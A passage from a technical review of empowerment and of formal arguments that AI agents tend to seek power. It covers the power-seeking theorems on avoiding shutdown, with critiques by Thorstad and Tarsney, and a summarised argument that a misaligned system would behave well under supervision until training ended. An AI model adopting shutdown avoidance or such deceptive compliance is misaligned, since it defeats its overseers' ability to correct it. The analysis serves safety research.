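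The agent could look further ahead, but this soon takes a lot of computation. Belikov suggests treating whole skills as single actions and measuring empowerment only when one skill ends and another begins. In a strategy game, such an action might be attacking or expanding a base, which takes many video frames. The agent then needs a description of the strategic situation instead of the pixels, and he proposes extracting the features that change most slowly. He regards the exact design as an open problem. This reply also depends on a designer's assumption that slowly changing features are the important ones.

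### Options that the agent never uses

Suppose an agent has a ticket valid for one journey to any of eight cities, and there is nothing to do on arrival. Holding the ticket gives the agent 3 bits of empowerment, and using it leaves the agent with none. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore keeps the ticket indefinitely. Money is one of Klyubin and colleagues' own examples, and by the same reasoning, someone who only wanted options would never spend it.

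The qualifier "all else being equal" offers an answer, since someone with a reason to travel uses the ticket. This is consistent, but it means that the agent acts because of a goal, which has to come from outside empowerment.

Belikov looks to the environment instead. In the world he proposes, every action uses energy, and a tired agent moves more weakly and less accurately:

effective action = m(e)·a + σ(e)·noise

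Here e is the energy level. As energy runs out, m(e) falls and σ(e) rises. If full charge is 1 and the intended action has a standard deviation of 1, his example formulas give a capacity of 3.1 bits at 90% charge, 0.3 bits at 50% and almost nothing at 10%. This agent gets a much earlier warning than the one at the switch panel. If it adds up its expected empowerment over a long future, it now has a reason to leave its toy, find food and come back.

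The designer has put the relevant knowledge into the environment instead of the reward, by deciding where the food is, how much energy each action uses and how quickly control deteriorates. Real bodies have such constraints, so this is less arbitrary than inventing a reward. But scarcity gives the agent a reason to visit the food source, and once it has eaten, the panel is as attractive as before.

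Other agents might also disrupt a comfortable routine by competing for the toy or making its behaviour less predictable. Belikov notes that this can fail if the others are too regular or submissive to disturb anything, or if each agent settles on its own toy. Agents can also become toys for each other. If one sends any of eight messages at random and the other always gives a matching reply, the sender has 3 bits of control over what it hears next, but neither has achieved anything. He proposes testing these ideas with simulated predators and prey, including runs in which low energy doesn't weaken the agent, but has not reported any results.

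### Rewarding variety instead of control

Two related proposals keep the idea of open options but drop the requirement that the agent control the outcome. Causal entropic forcing steers a system towards states from which its possible future paths have the highest entropy. Kiefer notes that if empowerment is generalized so that the agent acts only at the first step, it corresponds to a version of causal entropic forcing in which the controller gives the system a single kick.

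Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, object that agents driven by either quantity tend to stay close to a favoured state. Their alternative, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards the agent for actually behaving in varied ways. Its value for a state is

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

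The first entropy measures how unpredictably the agent acts, and the second measures how unpredictably the world responds. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. Empowerment subtracts the unpredictability of the world's response, whereas maximum occupancy either leaves it out (β = 0) or rewards it (β > 0).

When α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the expected value of the next state. If all actions lead to equally good states, the agent picks at random. Death has a value of zero because the only action available is to stay dead. If all actions but one lead to death, the agent nearly always picks the one that keeps it alive. It therefore acts purposefully when in danger and playfully otherwise, although its reward has no term for food or survival.

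Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared maximum occupancy with empowerment on a grid of four rooms with a food source in the corner of each. The agents had nine actions and a limited store of energy. The maximum-occupancy agent moved through all four rooms and went almost directly to food when its energy was low. An agent with a five-step empowerment horizon preferred the middle of a room, and when low energy made it leave, it went only to the food source and back.

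In the cart-and-pole task, an episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. The maximum-occupancy agent used much of the track and swung the pole from side to side. The empowerment agent, with a three-step horizon, kept the pole close to upright. Its behavior varied little, and the variation came from errors in the approximate calculation of empowerment, so a more accurate calculation made the agent more predictable.

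This is good evidence that empowerment agents can tend to stay in a favoured state, but weaker evidence that maximum occupancy produces more competence. The comparison focused on variety of behaviour, which maximum occupancy maximizes, and someone who wanted a balanced pole would prefer the empowerment agent. The agents also differed in how far ahead they looked. The maximum-occupancy agent optimized a sum over the whole future, whereas the empowerment agent moved to the best nearby state after looking three or five steps ahead.

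The principle scales beyond small grids. A simulated four-legged robot rewarded only for the entropy of its actions learned to stay on its feet, walk, spin and sometimes jump. When the researchers added a food source and a risk of starvation, the robot went straight to the food and then wandered off.

However, useless actions can satisfy maximum occupancy even more easily than they satisfy empowerment. With β = 0 and no discounting, ten steps on the open grid score up to 23.2 bits, because the agent has five actions. Ten steps at a panel of ten dead buttons, with the option of pressing none, score 34.6 bits, although the panel's empowerment is zero. With β > 0, noise can also attract the agent. In one version of the four-room grid, actions in one room had random effects. Short-sighted agents were drawn to that room, but agents that gave more weight to the future avoided it.

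The survival instinct also depends on how the designer describes death. Kiefer argues that the division of the system into actions and states contains an implicit survival constraint. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show the importance of this constraint by replacing action entropy with a measure of how far the policy departs from random choice among the available actions. This removes the advantage of having more actions, and the agent becomes a random walker that does not try to avoid death. When β = 0, the same would happen if the designer listed nine ineffective actions for a dead agent instead of one. An empowerment agent would still avoid death, because none of the nine actions would change anything.

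### Being influenced as well as having influence

All these quantities concern what an agent does to the world or how freely it behaves. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, add the capacity to be influenced by what the agent observes, which they call plasticity. An agent that always follows the same script has none. Plasticity is the largest directed information from observations O to actions A over a chosen set of environments:

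plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A)

One version of directed information can measure how much observations in one period influence actions in another. Empowerment uses the same measure in the other direction, from actions to observations, and takes the maximum over agents.

An agent's actions are its environment's inputs, and its observations are the environment's outputs. For a given agent and environment, the agent's empowerment therefore equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's influence over Bob's play is Bob's plasticity. So no agent, however clever, has any empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions.

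Abel and colleagues also prove a trade-off between the two quantities. Over the same period, the information from actions to observations and the information from observations to actions add up to the total mutual information between the two sequences. That total can't exceed the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller, so if one quantity reaches this limit, the other must be zero.

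Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. Chance alone controls the light at one end of the corridor, and the mouse's control increases steadily from room to room until it is complete at the other end. In a simplified version, suppose that in the middle room the lever's position sets the light half of the time and a coin flip sets it otherwise. The light then disagrees with the lever a quarter of the time, so the mouse has 0.19 bits of control per step. The other 0.81 bits are new information that the mouse could respond to. In a room where it had complete control, the mouse would learn nothing new from the light.

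This gives a more general reason to doubt that control is enough. At the switch panel, everything the agent sees results from its own actions, so it has no chance to learn. Abel and colleagues suggest that designers should balance plasticity and empowerment, because an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to influence what happens.

The competition applies only within the same period, and an agent can observe first and act later. In the earlier example of two doors and a light, the agent had one bit of control if it responded to the light and none otherwise, so the light had to influence the agent before the agent could have any influence of its own.

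As a measure of learning, plasticity has the same weakness as empowerment, because it counts bits of influence whether or not they are useful. The robot that waves left for red cards and right for black has one bit of plasticity per card, although its waves achieve nothing. An agent that learns its way around an unfamiliar but fixed maze has none, because plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or internal state instead. That would give the maze learner some credit, but it would also credit an agent that memorized the cards. An agent that alternated between copying cards and flipping switches could score well on both plasticity and empowerment without being able to do anything useful.

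## The view that seeking options is seeking power

The argument for using empowerment in place of unknown goals is that options kept open now help with goals that arrive later. Some AI safety researchers see the same fact as a danger. If control over the future helps an agent whatever it wants, then agents have a reason to gain control even when their goals are unintended.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis of instrumental convergence, that very different agents are likely to pursue a few of the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because these raise the chances of achieving almost any final goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, infers from this that machines with badly specified objectives would compete with people for resources.

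Bostrom's argument was informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed a version that can be proved for reinforcement learning agents.

### Options and POWER

The main example is a small environment with states and actions but no fixed reward. From the starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can never return to that state. The right room has two inner states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay only in the lower one and must leave the upper one on the next step. Shutdown is a terminal state, so every action there leaves the agent where it is.

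In this theory, an option is a visit distribution, a list of how often the agent visits each state over its whole future when it follows a given policy. A visit after t steps counts as γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is below 1. The agent has one option from shutdown and two from the lower state of the left room, where it can stay put or alternate between the two states. It has three from a state in the right room, because it can also move to the other state and stay there.

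Multiplying the visits to each state by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the value of a policy. V*(s) is the highest value available from state s. Turner and colleagues average it over a distribution of reward functions R to get their measure of power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The remaining weights, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

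Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

| State | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower state | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.59 |
| Right room, either state | 2/3 | 0.67 |

One random reward averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3. In the right room, the agent can stay in the better state permanently. In the left room, it can collect the better of the two rewards on every odd-numbered step, but on even-numbered steps it is always in the lower state, whose reward averages 1/2. POWER therefore measures options by the reward they make available, whereas empowerment measures them in bits.

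### What "most reward functions" means

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If shutdown were the only state with a reward, it would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for most reward functions. There are infinitely many, so instead of counting them, they take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every such family of arrangements, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because it allows a tie.

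*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and these outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, and a fruit has it in the other four. Whenever death is best, swapping its reward with that of either fruit makes survival best.

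### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

One theorem compares two actions from the same state. Suppose the options after action a include all the options after action a′ once some pairs of states have swapped names. Turner and colleagues say that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. In that case, for most reward functions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ if the agent can't return to its starting state after a′. Action a is also at least as likely to be optimal if the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions or equivalent ones. Both results hold at every discount rate and, in the example, favour the right room over the left.

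The requirement of an exact copy is strict, and a little irregular noise in the environment can break it. A further theorem has conditions that more environments meet, but it applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the final state or cycle of states matters, not the route to it. If one set of these final patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set.

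It follows that the agent tends not to settle in a given state if it could settle elsewhere. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might cross the middle of a room without stopping. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown completely to end up elsewhere. If the agent could stay forever in any of ten states, one of them shutdown, and each has a different reward, then shutdown is best in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states.

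Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without proving it, that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They show that gaining POWER isn't always optimal. In one small environment with uniform random rewards, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with less POWER is optimal twice as often. This can happen because POWER averages how much reward the agent can get, while an action's chance of being optimal depends only on how often it beats the alternatives.

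### Power as a means and power as the goal

These theorems all concern agents with a goal other than keeping their options open. An agent whose goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to keep running until it has done so, and it gives up options whenever that helps. An agent that maximizes empowerment has options as its goal, so it would never use its ticket to one of eight cities.

The theorems are also of little use for predicting what an empowerment maximizer will do, because they are about what to expect when the reward is unknown. If the reward is empowerment, the designer knows it and can calculate what the agent will prefer. In the example, shutdown has zero bits of empowerment and the entrance to either room has one, so the agent never chooses shutdown, as long as shutdown falls within its horizon and its model represents shutdown as a loss of control. Among agents with other goals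 there are always exceptions, such as the one arrangement in ten that favours shutdown.

In another respect, though, an empowerment-maximizing agent seeks power more narrowly than an agent with a long-term goal. If its reward counts only the places it can reach in the next ten steps, it gains nothing from money that would take a month to earn. The agent with a long-term goal could seek money, allies or computing power, whichever served that goal. Making power the final goal guarantees some power-seeking, but the choice of sensor and horizon limits what the agent seeks.

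*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that an ideal reward-maximizing agent also maximizes empowerment, so that it seeks power for its own sake as well as for reward. The ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical construction by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits the agent's experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A related design, Self-AIXI, replaces the search over future actions with a prediction ζ of its own behaviour, and under suitable conditions it comes to perform as well as AIXI.

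The derivation starts from the variational lower bound on mutual information, which equals the true information minus a penalty for the decoder's errors. Hayashi and Takahashi replace the exact decoder with the optimal policy π* and the learned decoder with ζ. This gives, for k steps,

variational empowerment = I − E[ Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ) ]

As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the penalty goes to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum.

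But a smaller penalty makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent more control. An agent locked in a cell, for example, could learn to predict its own behaviour perfectly and still have zero empowerment. The derivation doesn't show that I itself rises, so it doesn't show that the agent seeks control.

Substituting policies for decoders causes a further problem. A decoder infers an action from what happened afterwards, whereas a policy chooses the action beforehand. If the policy takes the decoder's place, the action over a single step is exactly as predictable before the outcome as after it, so the mutual information is zero. For an optimal policy that always takes one best action, the single-step mutual information is zero anyway, because the action was never uncertain.

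The penalty isn't part of the original Self-AIXI either. Hayashi and Takahashi add it with a weight λ, and setting λ to zero recovers the original design. Their appendix makes λ positive in one place and negative in another. If λ is positive, their formula lowers the score of the actions that the optimal policy favours most. The paper reports no experiments. An agent with an empowerment bonus will value control for its own sake, but this follows from the bonus and not from AIXI. The claim that every ideal reward-maximizer has such a drive remains unproven.

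### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli add that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues that reward. The reward changes the network's weights, and the resulting behaviour can generalize in some other way.

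They respond by dropping the assumption of optimality. Let f(B|θ) be the probability that a decision procedure picks an outcome from set B when its setting is θ, which could be a reward function or something else. A setting favours B over A if f(B|θ) is greater than f(A|θ). The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there are n rearrangements that each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and the resulting settings are all different. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given setting, at least n favour B for each one that favours A. For the reward-maximizing Pac-Man player, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2.

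Many procedures are retargetable. One example from Turner and Tadepalli takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful training methods to be retargetable, because people want to use the same method for many tasks.

However, a player that picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets their condition and survives two times out of three, without seeking anything. The theorem describes how often decisions land in the larger set of outcomes, and it gives no reason to think that an agent would overcome obstacles to get there.

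Another weakness is that training doesn't choose goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only goals that fit what the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded in training for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end fit its behaviour equally well as goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

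Now suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can accept shutdown, which gives a reward once, or carry on to any of n states that it can revisit repeatedly. If its goal leads it to accept shutdown, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for each of the n states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for any one of these states produces a goal that leads the agent to carry on, because it can then collect the higher reward repeatedly. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, none of these swaps affects behaviour in training, so all the resulting goals fit the training equally well. For each compatible goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown, at least n others lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine states to revisit, at least 90% of compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

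The agent also has to value the future enough. If it reaches a state on its fourth step and never leaves, its visits there are together worth 7.29 immediate ones at γ = 0.9, but only 0.25 at γ = 0.5. The argument holds only if this number is above 1.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal compatible with its training, and that it can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Under these assumptions, training teaches the agent nothing about whether shutdown is better or worse than the alternatives. But a network that had learned to accept shutdown in many training situations might well do the same in new ones. They also assume that no reward is negative. If continuing could bring negative rewards, the agent might prefer shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar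 list all these assumptions and ask others to investigate how likely they are to hold.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could encourage power-seeking. A capable system with the wrong goals would expect its supervisors to punish bad behaviour, so it would behave well and earn high reward, which would reinforce those goals. It would seek power more openly once it could tell that training was over. Power-seeking goals could survive training this way, but the argument is informal and presupposes a system that already has such goals and understands its situation.

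### Are rearranged goals a fair sample?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the strongest case against counting goals, using a thought experiment called Dreamland. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. Once inside, the agent can go anywhere in the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

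For instance, if Dreamland has 990 states, the outside world has 10, and the agent can settle in any of them, then 99% of the states are in Dreamland. When each state gets an independent random reward, the highest is therefore in Dreamland 99% of the time. Both measures count distinctions that hardly anyone cares about, which is also why the ten useless switches attracted an empowerment maximizer.

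Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states doesn't tell us what agents want, so the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that agents will avoid it. The second option seems right. It doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown, but predicting that they won't requires knowing something about their goals.

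Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped. The person's honesty still isn't luck, because people don't acquire values at random as they grow up. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements of values that favor crime, but doesn't make crime more likely. Whether the theorems predict anything about real agents therefore depends on how training forms values, which the theorems don't model. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

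Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research and explained why, which Thorstad presented as evidence that training can instil decent values. But Turner had already pointed out that a system may know what people want and still not do it. A refusal in conversation is better evidence that the system knows what people want than that it is motivated to do it.

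Thorstad also argues that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would serve its goals. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reply to Bostrom's informal thesis, but it has less force against the theorems, because a reward function can already include such scruples by giving a low reward to states in which the agent has robbed a bank. The example is again a reason to doubt the assumption that all arrangements are equally likely.

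The strongest objections to the instrumental argument are much weaker when applied to an agent built to maximize empowerment. Its goal isn't drawn at random, so it doesn't matter whether the draw is fair. Dreamland would still attract the agent if its sensor could tell the states apart. But Thorstad's remaining point applies to both kinds of agent. The theorems establish at most a tendency to avoid shutdown, which is far less than disempowering humanity.

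### Power that can't always be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find what is true in the thesis without assuming a particular kind of environment or reward. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from. The agent's preferences are random. Any rearrangement of them is equally likely, and only indifference to everything is ruled out.

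If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because a living agent can usually get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. If one position offers only a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, plus others, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

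These results sound nearly tautological. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's warning that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, so the thesis is easy to establish but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would give something up for power. An agent that can extend its range in every direction will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

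Most real choices, however, give up some options in exchange for others. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each. The table gives the agent's chance of a good outcome.

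| Agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants a position where it can rule out the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please wants a position where it can favour the best, so neither position is more powerful for both agents. Empowerment is higher in the first position, at 0.42 bits against 0.21, but the hard-to-please agent would be wrong to choose on that basis.

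Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a real chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve nearly any preferences, so the trade-offs of seeking it matter less. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life, the thesis may predict very little. He doesn't argue that real machines will have random preferences, and he leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when it has little chance of gaining it.

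None of this settles whether an agent that gains power takes it from others. Tarsney points out that if a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, then each has absolute power over the toppings. Thorstad reports a related argument by Gallow that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

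Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, but it can also arise over control itself. Suppose two agents can set the same lamp. The agent that sets it last has one bit of control over its final state, and the other has none. If both maximize empowerment, each has a reason to keep the other away from the switch, even though neither cares whether the lamp is on.

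## Whether empowerment and power over goals rank situations alike

The power-seeking theorems compare states by POWER, the average reward an agent could obtain over many possible reward functions. An agent that maximizes empowerment compares them by empowerment, which is measured in bits. The theorems therefore apply to that agent only if both measures rank states in the same order, and the two rankings differ on Turner's example graph.

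### Two rooms with one bit each

The agent can stay in either state of the graph's right room, but only in the lower state of its left room. From a state where it can stay, it can be in either of that room's two states after any number of steps. Because transitions are deterministic, n-step empowerment from such a state is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, in both rooms at every horizon. POWER at γ = 0.9, however, is about 0.59 in the left room and 0.67 in the right.

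The end-state count doesn't show whether the agent can stay where it arrives. An agent that likes the upper-left state can be there at step 10 or step 11, but not both. Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, concerns one moment, whereas the agent receives reward at every step.

A small change to the left room breaks the tie and makes the two measures rank the rooms in opposite orders. Suppose the left room has a second upper state, which also forces the agent back down on the next step. The agent can now end in any of three states, so its empowerment in the lower state rises to 1.58 bits at every horizon. With uniform random rewards, its POWER is (3/4 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.63 at γ = 0.9, which is still below the right room's 0.67. An empowerment maximizer would choose the enlarged left room, although the right room offers more reward on average.

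### Turner's counterexamples

Turner and colleagues compare the two measures in an appendix, and Turner repeats the comparison in his thesis. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, which ignores how much the agent discounts the future. They also give three small environments where they think empowerment misjudges control.

In one of these, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. For example, if an agent in a hallway must step into one of two rooms and then step back out, its empowerment in the hallway is 1 bit at odd horizons and zero at even ones. POWER, however, always converges as γ approaches 1.

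The other two environments have equal empowerment at every horizon, but one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. For example, two restaurants might both serve soup or salad, followed by cake or fruit. The first sells only set menus, soup with fruit and salad with cake, while the second lets diners choose each course separately. Both restaurants have two possible states after the first course and two after the second, so the diner has 1 bit of empowerment at either horizon. But someone who likes soup and cake can have both only at the second restaurant.

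Turner and colleagues concede that a different version of empowerment might handle these cases. They suggest measuring the capacity from actions to the whole trajectory of states produced by a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. They still consider POWER better suited to such environments because it is based on optimal value.

Their suggestion does break the tie on the original graph. From the lower-left state, stationary policies produce two trajectories, staying put and alternating. From a state in the right room they produce three, because the agent can also move across and stay there. That gives 1 bit for the left state and 1.58 bits for the right. However, the extra trajectory doesn't explain the extra POWER. As Turner and colleagues point out, no reward function makes alternating between the two right-hand states better than settling in the better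 one. If we leave out alternation in the right room for this reason, each room has two useful trajectories and the tie returns, so the right room's extra POWER comes from having better options rather than more of them.

### Whether feedback or paths would help

Supporters of empowerment can also reply that the 2005 definition is out of date. It was open-loop, and newer versions let the agent respond to what it observes. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) defines one such version, process empowerment, as the largest mutual information, over all policies that can react to observations, between the final state and everything the agent did and observed on the way there.

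The "Windy Bridge" test compares open-loop empowerment with process empowerment on a grid where a narrow bridge over water leads to a large open area and wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, because a fixed sequence of steps often ends in the water. An agent that always moved to increase this measure would never cross. Process empowerment rises steadily from the near side to the open area, because an agent that sees where the wind has blown it can correct its course.

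This is an improvement in noisy worlds, but it doesn't help with Turner's graph. Tiomkin and colleagues show that process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment when nothing is random. Process empowerment also counts only the final state, so both rooms still have an empowerment of 1 bit.

Process empowerment can also be positive when the agent has no control. Suppose a coin lands on a table and stays there, whatever the agent does. An agent that saw it land has a record that predicts the final state, so its process empowerment over two steps is 1 bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise the agent observes. They chose this form because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can calculate it.

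The definition by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoids this problem because directed information doesn't count the coin's effects as the agent's. The definition also counts whole paths. In the original left room, the agent can never be in the upper state twice in a row, so only 144 ten-step paths are possible, compared with 1,024 in the right room. The table shows how each measure ranks the three cases.

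| Measure | Left room | Left room with a second upper state | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states, any horizon | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Trajectories of stationary policies | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| All ten-step paths | 7.17 bits | 10.41 bits | 10 bits |
| POWER at γ = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Counting paths ranks the original two rooms in the same order as POWER, but no version of empowerment in the table reproduces POWER's order for all three. A better description of the outcome resolves Turner's particular counterexamples, but it can't make the measures equivalent, because the number of paths doesn't measure how well the best path would serve a given goal.

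### Measuring the goals a person would attain

Like potential empowerment, POWER has the weakness of counting outcomes that the agent doesn't know how to reach. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that everyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows. Their example has five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards and a patient agent, this version of POWER is 0.50 if the agent acts at random, 0.75 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 0.83 if it knows how to reach all five.

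Individual power starts from what someone would actually do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a measure of human power for AI systems to preserve, and objected that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They begin with a set of goals that a person might have. The capability C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. It depends on a model of the person's behaviour, which can include mistakes. Individual power combines the capabilities:

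individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from several conditions, including that unreachable goals make no difference and that powers in two unrelated settings add up. They also require reliable control to count for more than unreliable control, which makes ζ greater than 1, and they suggest ζ = 2. Two certain goals give 1 bit whatever the value of ζ. Four goals with a 50% chance each also give 1 bit when ζ = 1, but zero bits when ζ = 2.

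Individual power and empowerment rank the two lamp switches from the earlier example about random goals in opposite orders. If the goals are a red lamp and a green lamp, individual power with ζ = 1 is 0.85 bits for the switch that sometimes gives the wrong colour and 0.26 bits for the switch that sometimes leaves the lamp dark, but the second switch has slightly more empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment if a person makes a single choice, always picks the action most likely to achieve the goal, and could have any outcome as a goal. The same inequality guaranteed an agent a minimum chance of reaching a random goal. It fails if the person chooses badly. For example, someone who always presses the left of two working buttons has 1 bit of empowerment but zero individual power, because they would attain only one of the two goals.

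### From attainable goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Let G be the goal a person is pursuing, which an observer doesn't know, and let ξ be the path of states that results. Goal revelation is I(G; ξ | s), the information that the path gives about the goal. If there are N possible goals, all equally likely, it can't exceed log₂ N. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

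B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

B(s) is a minimum calculated from individual power. I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the path, and E(s) is closed-loop empowerment with the whole path as the outcome.

The minimum comes from imagining an observer who sees the path and guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. The theorem assumes that no path satisfies two goals, so this guess is never ambiguous. If people usually attain their goals, the observer usually guesses right. Fano's inequality then limits how much uncertainty can remain. An observer who is right with probability c has at most h(c) bits of uncertainty about whether the guess was right, where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. When the guess is wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) bits remain about which of the other goals it was. Subtracting both from the original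 log₂ N gives

B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

Here c = 2^(individual power) / N. When ζ = 1, c is the average capability. If c is at most 1/N, the value for a random guess, B is zero.

The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over policies, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those policies.

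Suppose a person in a lift is equally likely to want to go to the shop or the café. The lift goes to the chosen floor nine times in ten and otherwise gets stuck. The person also controls the lift's light and turns it on at random a quarter of the time, whatever their goal.

| Quantity | Bits | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from individual power, B | 0.53 | 1 − h(0.9) |
| Goal revelation | 0.90 | The floor reveals the goal unless the lift gets stuck |
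| Directed information | 1.71 | 0.90 for the floor and 0.81 for the light |
| Empowerment | 1.90 | 0.90 for the floor and 1 for the light |

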